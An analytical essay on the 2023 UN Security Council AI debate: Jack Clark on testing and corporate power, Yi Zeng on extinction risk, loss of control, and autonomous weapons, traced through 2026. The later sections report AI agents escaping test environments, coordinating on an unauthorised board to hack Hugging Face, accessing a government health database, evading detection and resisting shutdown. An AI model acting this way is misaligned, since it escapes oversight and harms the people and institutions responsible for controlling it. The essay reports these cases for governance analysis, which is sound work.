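Clark then asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of human labour rather than a technology. People can buy and sell this labour at the speed of a computer, he said, and it keeps getting cheaper and more capable. He added that only companies were developing it, and that whoever can make a substitute for human work and sell it to the world will gain influence over time.

This is the most original part of the speech, and it is about power more than safety. An AI system could work exactly as intended and still shift power to its owner. In his covering note to the published text, Clark wrote that many people who work on AI safety consider it more important than the concentration of power, whereas he saw the two as linked. He argued that even if developers fully solved safety, society might become so unstable that the achievement "may not mean much". He acknowledged that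 this position was somewhat controversial and promised to write more about it.

The argument depends on how many companies sell artificial workers. If dozens offer equally good ones, they will compete on price and most of the benefit will go to their customers. A supplier gains political leverage when its customers have no alternative. Clark expected the number of developers to stay small because few organisations have the computers, data and money. That was reasonable in 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with his remark that anyone with enough money and data could now "easily" create an artificial expert. If this does become easy, the first companies should lose some of their power, and the problem becomes misuse by many people.

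He also left out governments' power over companies. A state can tax a company, break it up, refuse to buy from it or forbid it to export. Moving AI into public hands would still leave power concentrated, and a government that controlled the best artificial labour might be more dangerous than a company, which has no police or army. Clark's phrase about a shared endeavour may be meant to avoid concentrating power in either companies or governments, but he never said who would share in what.

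Several members took up Clark's point about companies. Ghana's representative wanted the discussion to include the private sector and academia, since much AI development happens there. Switzerland's Pascale Baeriswyl credited Clark with showing the need for a framework shared by governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy came closest to Clark's complaint, saying that governments had consistently lagged behind private companies in regulating digital technology and that states should now lead. He then praised a nonbinding Russian code of AI ethics that the country's major technology companies had developed.

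### From a test result to a decision

Clark proposed evaluating AI systems by testing what they can do, how people might misuse them and how they fail. He said that people go through rigorous tests before they join the emergency services or the military, and asked why AI should not. There were no standards or even best practices for testing the most advanced systems for discrimination, misuse or safety. Governments therefore found it hard to write rules that would hold developers to account, and companies had an information advantage.

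Clark was roughly right about the state of testing. A small American group, later renamed METR, had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude that spring to see whether they could act on their own, and companies hired people to probe their models for weaknesses. But these were experiments, and nobody had agreed on which tests a model had to pass. The policies Clark cited as encouraging also varied widely in force. The US representative described his country's framework, one of Clark's four examples, as a voluntary set of guidelines.

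Clark said that with reliable evaluations governments "will be able to hold companies accountable". But a test only gives a government information. To hold a company accountable, the government also needs a right to see the system before release, and a legal means to delay or forbid the release if the result is bad. Clark's comparison with human workers depends on similar powers. A medical examination for firefighters protects people only if the fire service can require applicants to take it and turn away those who fail.

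China's Zhang Jun came closer to connecting corporate power with testing. He wanted stronger "detection and evaluation" throughout an AI system's life so that humans could pause it at critical moments, but he did not say who would have the power to do so.

Test results can be useful even without legal force. Customers can refuse a product that does badly, insurers can charge more to cover it, journalists can publish the results, and lawmakers can use them to write rules they otherwise couldn't. Clark's claim that sensible regulation starts with the ability to measure is too strong, since governments can require companies to report accidents or pay for harm without knowing how to test a model. But he was right that a rule treating dangerous systems differently from harmless ones only works if someone can tell them apart.

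But if some faults appear only after release, as Clark's own account of unpredictability implies, tests before release will miss them. Testers can search for known dangers, but a clean result may only mean that they ran the wrong tests. Clark did not say that evaluation would therefore have to continue for as long as people used the system.

Most countries would also gain less from public testing than Clark implied. Only a few of the Council's fifteen members had companies that built advanced AI. Gabon or Malta could learn from a good public test what it was buying, but neither could make an American developer change its design. Only the countries where developers were already based could require such changes.

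### A founder's interest in regulation

Clark owned part of a company in the industry he wanted scrutinized. His testimony carries some weight because he was telling governments not to rely on firms like his own, and he named his company's model, Claude, alongside ChatGPT and Google's Bard as a product of "corporate interests". He also knew from working in the industry how little outsiders could see of it.

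But Clark's advice was largely in line with his interests. Paying for research on testing was among the least burdensome things for Anthropic that governments could have done about AI in 2023, since it would not have slowed the company down or required it to obtain a licence. A company that advertises safety can also expect to benefit from public safety tests. Clark also said that any failed approach to regulation would start with "grand policy ideas" that lacked effective measurement. This is a sound warning against unenforceable rules, but a developer could use the same argument to delay almost any rule until the science of testing had matured. Clark did not say how good the tests had to be before governments could act.

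None of this makes his argument wrong, and anyone can check whether standards existed or whether companies owned the computers. His interest matters more for his judgement, "based on my experience", that testing deserved priority, because the Council had to take that judgement partly on trust. It heard from no independent evaluator or critic of the companies who might have ranked the options differently.

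Sceptics at the time complained more broadly about AI executives who asked for regulation. According to the report on ClickOrlando, they argued that rules could benefit the rich companies that moved first, led by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. This is plausible, since a test that costs the same for every model takes a larger share of a small company's budget. But the objection applies less to Clark's proposal than to a licensing system. If the public pays for the tests, and governments require them only for the most powerful models, a start-up with a modest product bears little of the cost. The objection applies again if the tests become compulsory and developers have to pay for them, and by then Anthropic might be one of the companies that can afford to.

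Clark himself warned that governments risked regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, if they failed to invest in evaluation. In his version, capture comes from ignorance, because officials who cannot examine a system must ask its maker about it and will tend to see the risks as the maker does. The sceptics feared capture through rules that the leading companies help to write. Both can happen at once, and testing protects against the first only if governments employ people who can design the tests. If they borrow the tests and the experts from the companies, the industry will control the measurements too. "State capacity", a phrase Clark used once without explaining it, is therefore perhaps the most important part of his proposal.

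### Testing since 2023

Governments did invest in testing. In November 2023 Britain turned its AI taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, and the United States set up its own. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and Australia followed. The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and the American one has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since October 2026.

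These bodies have the staff and methods that Clark said governments lacked, but they have mostly relied on companies to give them access to models. The European Union's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, carry out its own evaluations and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. This is the closest any large market has come to giving government testers a legal right of access. Even so, PPC Land (2026) reported that the European Commission got access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, through an agreement with the company.

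The United States moved towards mandatory testing of AI systems and then away from it. President Biden's order of October 2023 called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations", and according to the law firm Linklaters it imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary system. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using classified tests of their ability to attack or defend computers. Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before public release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry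 wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

The order expressly bars using this system to create a compulsory licence. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), nevertheless saw the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before release. The tests are narrower than those Clark wanted because they do not cover discrimination or biology. Other governments also learn little from them because they are secret.

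Private evaluators have gained more access than any of these arrangements guarantee. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI described agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays.

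An early result shows the limits of outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published report, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but it means that although a few outsiders now know what the company knows, the public still sees only what the company agrees to publish.

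### Private power since 2023

Ten days after Trump signed his voluntary order, his government showed it could stop a release without any of these mechanisms. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

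In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the American government, Britain's institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before its launch, and that none had found a general way around them. It said the directive arrived at 5.21 p.m. without details of the concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a narrow method of bypassing the safeguards, and said that other public models could do what the method had unlocked. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

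By Anthropic's account, the government had a great deal of power and used it on thin evidence, or at least on evidence it did not share, which was nearly the opposite of the weakness Clark had described. On 30 June the company announced that the controls were gone. Fortune (2026) quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That is a different standard from safety, and no published test measures it.

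The episode shows that a government is not helpless before an AI company, at least when the company is in its own territory. Clark's worry about who directs the technology day to day has held up better. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that Trump brought technology executives together at the end of September to sign a voluntary framework for regulating themselves. Clark had told the Council that governments should not leave AI solely to such people.

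Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its flotation, describes a company that must balance profit against the public benefit of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders, including Clark, holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can, together with the employees, overrule the trust.

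This arrangement may protect the company's safety work from shareholders who want faster profits. But it does not share control with the public, and it leaves seven people in charge of one of the few firms Clark had warned about. The sale went ahead on 19 November. According to the Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it was the largest in history, and the first day's trading valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, nearly twice the $965 billion investors had valued it at shortly before the government shut down its best models.

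## Yi Zeng's testimony and the warnings of loss of control

Jack Clark told the Council that AI systems behave unpredictably. Yi Zeng, who spoke next, went further and suggested that they might wipe out humanity. He was the only speaker that morning to use the word "extinction" and the only one to mention superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every kind of thinking. Several others raised the related danger of loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's intentions and nobody can correct or stop them.

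### A personal view

Zeng directs a research centre on the ethics and governance of AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, he led the drafting of the principles, a voluntary code that a Beijing research institute released in May 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Peking and Tsinghua universities endorsed it on the day of its release. Under the code, developers should make their systems more controllable. The code also encourages research on the risks of superintelligence and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks.

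*Yi Zeng*, a profile by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists him as an expert in UNESCO's group on AI ethics, which prepared the first draft of the recommendations Guterres had just mentioned to the Council. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Zeng had also signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and a one-sentence statement that May saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. MIRI, an American research group that campaigns against building superintelligence, collects statements suggesting that China would cooperate on AI, so its memo is a poor guide to Chinese opinion as a whole, though readers can check the signatures it reports.

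Zeng told the Council that he was giving his "personal view". He worked for a state academy and, according to his UNIDIR profile, is on a Chinese national committee for AI governance, but he does not seem to have been speaking for the government. China's ambassador, who spoke later in the meeting, did not mention extinction or support Zeng's one request to the Council.

### Systems that do not understand

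Zeng began by arguing that researchers were neglecting biodiversity, the climate and peace. Most projects that use AI for the UN's development goals concern education and health care, he said, and very few concern these three areas. He then said that current AI, including generative AI, consists of "information-processing tools that seem intelligent" but have no real understanding, so people cannot trust them as responsible agents in decision-making.

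Lack of understanding is a weak basis for that conclusion. People trust calculators, which understand nothing about arithmetic, because they give the right answer. Researchers also disagree about what would count as understanding in a machine, and Zeng offered no test for it. His argument was stronger where he used the word "responsible", because a government can make an official explain a disastrous decision and dismiss him for it, but it cannot do this to a program.

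Zeng also opposed using AI to automate diplomacy, especially negotiations between countries. In the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), his own text of the speech, he wrote only that this could be catastrophic. The UN Security Council's verbatim record includes a reason, that AI might exploit and amplify human weaknesses such as deception and distrust. He did not object to AI that assists people. But a tired negotiator who accepts every draft AI offers has more or less handed over the decision. Zeng seems to have recognised this problem, at least for weapons, since he warned against overloading the people responsible for controlling them.

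Zeng found it "strange, misleading and even irresponsible" that chatbots write "I think" and "I suggest" when there is no "I" in the model. He said AI should never pretend to be human. Developers could remove the first person from their chatbots fairly easily, but a program that wrote "the evidence suggests" might sound more authoritative and mislead people more. His demand makes more sense as a rule that people must always be told when they are dealing with a machine.

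Later that morning, Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy read out an AI program's answer to whether AI threatened international peace, and said that artificial intelligence agreed with his government. He may have been joking, but he was presenting a text generator as a witness, which was very close to the confusion Zeng had described.

### How a tool without understanding could be dangerous

Zeng then said that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction. This seems to contradict what he had just told the Council, that current AI was not truly intelligent.

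The statements are compatible if Zeng uses "intelligence" to mean understanding, while danger depends on what a system does and what people allow it to do. A virus, for example, can kill millions without understanding anything. Zeng treated the lack of understanding as part of the danger. He said that people had found no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses, and that such a system "would not even know what we mean by humans, death and life".

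That makes his position consistent, but the near-term claim is still unconvincing. A virus spreads by itself, whereas the chatbots of 2023 could do little harm unless people acted on what they wrote. People do lack protection against manipulation, but that alone would not make them extinct. One could construct a route to extinction from Zeng's other remarks, in which governments let AI systems negotiate for them, the systems feed their distrust, and a crisis ends in nuclear war. That is a reason to fear a catastrophe, but people would have to go along with every step, and even a nuclear war might leave survivors. Zeng did not describe this route or any other, and he gave no estimate of how likely extinction was.

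Zeng's long-term argument is about superintelligence, which did not exist in 2023. He said that people have not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humanity, and that finding a solution may take decades. This argument does not depend on his complaint about AI's lack of understanding, since a superintelligence might understand people very well and still not care about them. He added that, according to his preliminary research, people may need to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment.

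Zeng did not explain this last remark. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a comment of his from 2023 that makes the reasoning clearer. He said that a future superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants, and asked why it should be kind to us if we cannot treat other kinds of life with kindness.

A superintelligence could destroy people without hating them if its aims conflicted with our survival, just as people who build a road across an anthill do not hate the ants. In a March 2024 interview quoted by MIRI, Zeng said many people believed that a superintelligence would compete with humans for resources.

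The part about kindness is weaker. A machine has no obvious motive to copy our treatment of animals, or to reward us for improving it. Developers choose a system's training data and the behaviour they reward, and these choices probably matter much more. Zeng could reply that AI systems learn from records of what people say and do, so a crueller world supplies crueller examples. But that would make human conduct one influence among several, which is a much weaker claim than his that the "biggest bottleneck" to coexistence lies in humans.

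Near-term and long-term AI also require different safeguards. Having a competent person make each important decision helps when a tool understands too little, but it may be useless against a superintelligence, which could deceive or persuade that person. Zeng called for human control throughout his speech, but for superintelligence he offered only more time, more research and cooperation among all humans.

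Glenn, a futures researcher, blurred this difference three days after the meeting when he summarised Zeng as wanting near-term and long-term strategies against extinction by superintelligence. He also complained that no speaker had distinguished between existing narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence. This criticism is fair to most of the speakers but slightly unfair to Zeng, who at least gave different reasons for fearing AI now and later.

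### A working group for the Council

Zeng was "quite sure" that the Council could not solve the problem that day. He suggested that it consider setting up a working group on AI for peace and security to deal with near-term and long-term challenges. He said that experts could work together more flexibly and scientifically, would find it easier to reach a consensus on technical questions, and could then help Council members make decisions.

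Zeng's proposal for a working group was modest and addressed a real weakness, since the members had heard two AI specialists for perhaps fifteen minutes and had no plan to hear from them again. But he may have expected too much of such a group. The Council's existing working groups consisted of diplomats from all fifteen members and worked by consensus. Under the same rules, Russia, which doubted that the Council should be discussing AI, could have blocked anything of substance. A group of scientists would also have been new to the Council, where an "expert" is usually the diplomat who follows a subject for their country's mission.

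None of the fifteen members took up the proposal. Zhang Jun of China came closest when he said the Council could conduct in-depth studies of AI's use and impact in conflicts, but he did not say who would carry them out.

The Council did not set up the working group later either, although it continued to discuss AI. According to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the United States convened a second formal meeting in December 2024 and South Korea a third in September 2025. Members still disagreed about the Council's role, and some preferred to leave the subject to the General Assembly and specialised forums. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, concluded that the permanent members lacked the consensus needed to create a dedicated body on AI. It recommended regular briefings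 and better use of the Council's existing tools.

The centre also listed five gaps in the Council's ability to deal with AI, beginning with its lack of structured access to technical expertise. Zeng had identified the same gap three years earlier. He later joined Guterres's advisory body, whose recommendations led to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel does much of what Zeng wanted a working group to do, except that it reports to the whole UN membership and is not allowed to study military AI.

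### Loss of control in the other speeches

Guterres had raised existential risk before Zeng spoke, but he attributed the warning to the creators of generative AI and did not explain how such a disaster might happen. Five of the fifteen members then touched on loss of control, but they had rather different things in mind.

Takei of Japan asked whether humanity had the self-discipline to control AI. He answered that people "can and should" control it, and offered his political motto, "instead of worrying, deal with it". He treated control as a matter of will and left out the possibility that developers will try hard to control a system and fail.

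Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Gonçalves, took that possibility more seriously. He said that fears of AI advancing too fast for people to control it safely warranted caution, and that certain models already had capabilities beyond their creators' understanding and control. He recalled the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. The comparison is a good one because the broom keeps doing what the apprentice told it to do, without any hostility.

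Gonçalves was less reliable on the technology. He said that AI models had become "self-programming machines" in a continuous loop of self-improvement, but in 2023 people still wrote the training programs and decided when to run them. His description fits 2026 better. MIRI reports that in September 2026 the body that sets China's AI standards wrote of a self-accelerating trend towards AI that improves itself.

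Zhang Jun warned that AI's effects might exceed the limits of human understanding. He did not want the technology to run away "like a wild horse", and he called for a "pause button" that people could press at critical moments. The Chinese mission's English version, which MIRI quotes, uses "stop button" instead. Such a button would work only if somebody noticed the danger in time and the system could not resist or keep running on other computers. It would not stop copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

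Pérez Loose of Ecuador was the only speaker to mention alignment, the research problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He described it as ensuring that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us", and said that Einstein, Oppenheimer and von Neumann had asked the same question. Their question was somewhat different, because nuclear physicists feared what governments would do with the bomb, not that the bomb would have aims of its own. Pérez Loose was describing misuse, although he used the language of loss of control.

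Albania's Hoxha sounded the most sceptical, saying that "some, more alarmist" people had gone as far as warning that AI might endanger civilisation. But he also said that the rapid spread of a technology that even its designers did not fully understand "raises serious questions, and rightly". He thought deliberate misuse would be much harder to prevent than biased results, and he said far more about misuse than about any danger to civilisation.

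The other ten members, Britain, the United Arab Emirates, the United States, Brazil, Switzerland, Ghana, France, Malta, Gabon and Russia, did not raise loss of control as a general danger. Ghana and Malta came near it. Ghana's representative feared "non-human control", but only of weapons, and Malta's mentioned unintended consequences without specifying them. Russia's Polyanskiy more or less rejected the idea, saying that the main threat came from AI's unscrupulous champions in the West and not from AI itself.

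Britain's silence is the most surprising, because its concept note had mentioned expert warnings that AI might endanger humanity, and it was about to host a summit on AI safety. Cleverly told the Council only that governments and companies should minimise "the risks to humanity" and that AI should be "safe and predictable by design". Perhaps he thought a warning about losing control of AI would not fit a speech in which he promised immense gains.

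### Mozambique's condition

Gonçalves's proposed treaty on AI depended on credible evidence of existential risk. The condition sounds reasonable, but it is hard to apply. Nobody can wait to observe an extinction, so the evidence would have to concern the conditions that could lead to one:

- AI systems can cause harm on an enormous scale.
- They act against their instructions in real use as well as in tests.
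- They can avoid detection, or resist attempts to switch them off.
- Known safety methods do not reliably correct this behaviour.

Evidence for one of these does not establish the rest. For example, a system that disobeys but can do little damage is a nuisance, while a very powerful system that reliably follows instructions is dangerous mainly if people misuse it.

Gonçalves also did not say how likely the disaster had to be. He had just told the Council that some models were beyond their creators' control and that this brought the "potential for catastrophic outcomes", so he presumably required more than potential. But Wasil and Durgin quote the American congressman Don Beyer, who argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of humanity's end was too serious to ignore. By that standard, Gonçalves's condition may already have been met when he stated it.

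Governments would also need someone to judge the evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is now the obvious candidate, since it has a mandate to document where scientists agree and disagree. But it is not allowed to prescribe policy, and a government that did not want a treaty could point to the disagreements the panel documents.

Treaties also take years to negotiate, so if talks began only once the evidence was convincing, the rules might arrive long after the danger. Governments could avoid this delay by agreeing in advance on what would trigger action. In a similar recommendation from 2023, which Wasil and Durgin also quote, an international group of scientists called for clear red lines that, if an AI system crossed them, would require its immediate termination. Mozambique's condition could have signalled when to act if it had included such thresholds. As it stands,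 it allows governments to postpone the decision indefinitely.

### The evidence by 2026

France did not mention loss of control in 2023, but brought it to the Council on 23 September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), that meeting was the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Existential danger had come up at the South Korean debate a year earlier, but the United Nations summary links it to misuse and weapons.

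The speakers in 2026 were blunter than Clark had been. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the scientific panel's co-chair, said some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection.

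He had recent cases to draw on. The Center on International Cooperation recounts that the AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of OpenAI's test environments and coordinated on an unauthorised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the testers would score them.

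On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics. The access occurred in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor. The delay is more worrying, because a government cannot press Zhang's pause button during an incident it learns about three months later.

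The scientific panel's July report also found that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to switch them off, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. The panel wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents would follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating. The violations matter more than the lack of a guarantee, which is weak evidence by itself because little can be scientifically guaranteed about any complicated machine.

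These cases go a long way towards meeting Mozambique's condition. In them, AI systems acted against instructions outside the laboratory, and safeguards failed to stop them. But the cases do not show that any system could do harm on the scale of extinction or resist for long if people were determined to switch it off. A cautious reader could conclude that AI has begun to pose a risk of this kind, while a sceptic could object that hacking a website falls far short of ending humanity. Gonçalves's wording does not settle which is right, and governments have not agreed on the treaty he had in mind.

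Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a very different standard at the same meeting. According to Xinhua, he said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This would put the burden of proof on developers, whereas Gonçalves would have governments wait for evidence of danger. Altman's rule would be much stricter if anybody enforced it, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could have met it that summer. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of the company that OpenAI's agents had hacked, also spoke.

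Chinese officials had also become more explicit. MIRI reports that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" to be constantly improved. Two months later the Chinese standards body listed deception and autonomous disobedience among the risks of AI models, and discussed industry reports of systems that resisted shutdown or escaped containment.

### Zeng's later positions

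Zeng has since moved further into AI safety. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and MIRI counts him among the leaders of the national AI safety institute that China founded in February 2025.

His warning has changed little, though he now explains it more fully. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview from February, he described AGI as an information-processing tool and superintelligence as something like a living entity, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people might be unable to follow. This supports reading his two claims of 2023 as compatible. But his account ties loss of control too closely to consciousness. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their testers' control, and consciousness isn't needed to explain what they did.

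At the end of April 2026, Zeng spoke in Washington at a public meeting on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders convened. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) lists two scholars from China and two from North America on the panel. MIRI quotes Zeng as saying that there was neither scientific evidence nor "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough". In 2023 he had told the Council that a solution might take decades.

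In the China Daily interview, Zeng predicted that the usual method of aligning AI, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, would probably fail with a superintelligence. He thought rules imposed from outside would not be enough, and hoped the solution might be for such a system to develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism. He did not explain how anyone could distinguish real empathy from a good imitation, although he had objected in 2023 to machines that pretend to be human.

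In the meantime, he wanted developers to "slow down a bit" and put safety first. He also wanted an effective international institution to coordinate AI governance, and thought the UN's scientific panel and annual Dialogue should go further. He placed the greater responsibility for preventing reckless development on countries with advanced AI, which include his own.

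## Autonomous weapons and human control of nuclear weapons

Zeng also told the Council that people must keep effective control of every weapon that uses AI, and must always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. Guterres had already asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning certain lethal autonomous weapons, and to agree that people should never give up control of nuclear weapons. Governments missed the treaty deadline and, as of December 2026, have not begun negotiations. The principle of human control over nuclear weapons has won more support, though the nuclear powers have mostly accepted it only in narrow wording.

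### What Guterres asked for

Guterres said that *A New Agenda for Peace* would call on states to conclude negotiations by 2026 on a legally binding instrument. The instrument would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that "function without human control or oversight" and that nobody could use without breaking international humanitarian law.

It is not clear how these two conditions fit together. If the ban covers only weapons that both lack human control and cannot be used lawfully, it is narrow. States already may not use a weapon that cannot be used lawfully, so the treaty would mainly stop them from building and owning it. A government that insisted its autonomous weapon could be used lawfully would escape the ban. But Guterres may have meant that no weapon without human control can be lawful, in which case the treaty would ban them all. Earlier in the speech he had agreed with experts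 who wanted to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons without human control, and he attached no other condition. The broader reading is probably closer to his view, but negotiators would have to choose between the two.

"Oversight" is also weaker than control. Someone who watches twenty drones on a screen and can call them back is overseeing them, even if the drones choose their own targets and strike faster than anyone can react. Guterres's proposed ban might not apply to them.

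The speech also omitted the call for regulation in the policy brief published two days later, which asked states to ban the worst autonomous weapons and regulate all others. Neither measure clearly applies to software that recommends targets to an officer, because the officer formally makes the decision. Guterres did not define an autonomous weapon or say where states should negotiate.

His request on nuclear weapons was much looser. He asked governments to agree, as a "general principle", that people must always keep control of nuclear weapons, but he set no deadline and did not ask for a treaty. He presented the principle as an addition to the recommendations in his policy brief.

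He also did not say which parts of a nuclear force people must control. Sensors scan for an incoming attack, officers judge whether the warning is real, a leader decides whether to fire, and crews carry out the order. A state could leave the decision to fire to a human leader and automate much of what comes before it. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If he had accepted the warning, people would still have decided whether to launch, but based on false information.

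### The rules of war

International humanitarian law is the body of law that governs how people fight, whatever the reason for the war. Ecuador and Malta invoked three of its rules by name:

- **Distinction:** attackers must distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
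- **Precaution:** they must take all feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a less harmful weapon, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Distinction requires more than recognising a uniform or a rifle, because soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are no longer lawful targets, and a farmer may carry a gun. Proportionality is harder still for a machine. Software can estimate how many people a bomb will kill, but whether that number is excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying a bridge is a value judgement, and the bridge may matter less an hour later.

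Malta's representative concluded that machines cannot make human-like decisions under these rules. But the law does not necessarily require a machine to make them. A commander could make the judgement beforehand, for example when sending a weapon for twenty minutes into a stretch of sea that contains only warships. The commander could not properly make that judgement in advance if the same weapon were left to roam a city for a week. This is why negotiators have spent so much time on limits to where, for how long and against what an autonomous weapon may operate.

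Supporters of these weapons also argue that machines could protect civilians. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the United States told a meeting in Geneva in November 2026 that proper use of autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. That may be true of a missile that steers away from a bus. It is a good argument against banning every autonomous function, but a weaker one against rules on how commanders use them.

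### The Geneva talks and consensus

Guterres counted the guiding principles on autonomous weapons among his "entry points" for governing AI. They come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict. In 2016 they decided to set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. The group has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

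The group agreed on ten principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, and the CCW's members then adopted all eleven. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and policymakers should not treat the machines as human. States must also check whether new weapons are lawful and should consider the danger that terrorists will acquire them. In the Council, Brazil quoted principle (b), under which people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine.

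None of the eleven principles prohibits any weapon or specifies how much control a person must have over one. Principle (b) requires human responsibility, which is different from control, so an army could comply by naming the officer who will answer for a weapon's mistakes, even if the weapon selects whom to kill.

The CCW's practice is to decide by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement. One advantage is that a rule accepted by all the members, including the major military powers, is more likely to change what armies do. In 1995 the members banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war. But consensus also limits any agreement to what the least willing state will accept. A government that disliked a protocol on autonomous weapons could stop the others from making one in the CCW, even though it could stay out of the protocol itself, which would bind only the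 states that joined (111 have joined the one on lasers).

### What the members wanted

UN Security Council members took a wide range of positions on military AI. Most condemned or at least expressed concern about machines that kill without human control, but few said what they would do about them.

| Member | Position on military AI | Instrument or forum |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI raises moral questions about accountability for lethal decisions | None named |
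| Japan | Military use should be responsible, transparent and based on law | Rule-making in the CCW |
| Mozambique | Listed warfare among the fields AI could enhance | None named for weapons |
| United Arab Emirates | AI could help keep responses in a conflict proportionate | None named for weapons |
| China | No autonomous killing by machines; no use of AI to seek military hegemony | None named for weapons |
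| United States | Military use can be ethical and improve security | Its own voluntary declaration |
| Brazil | Meaningful human control | "Robust norms"; cited a CCW principle |
| Switzerland | Prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons | UN processes |
| Ghana | Autonomous weapons are a foremost concern | Voluntary notifications between states |
| France | Future conflicts must respect humanitarian law | A framework from the CCW experts |
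| Ecuador | Ban autonomous weapons if control and lawful use are not assured | Binding framework for AI |
| Malta | Ban autonomous weapons that use AI; regulate lawful systems | None named for the ban |
| Gabon | No position | None named |
| Albania | AI could power autonomous weapons | None named for weapons |
| Russia | Leave the subject to specialists | The CCW and its expert group |

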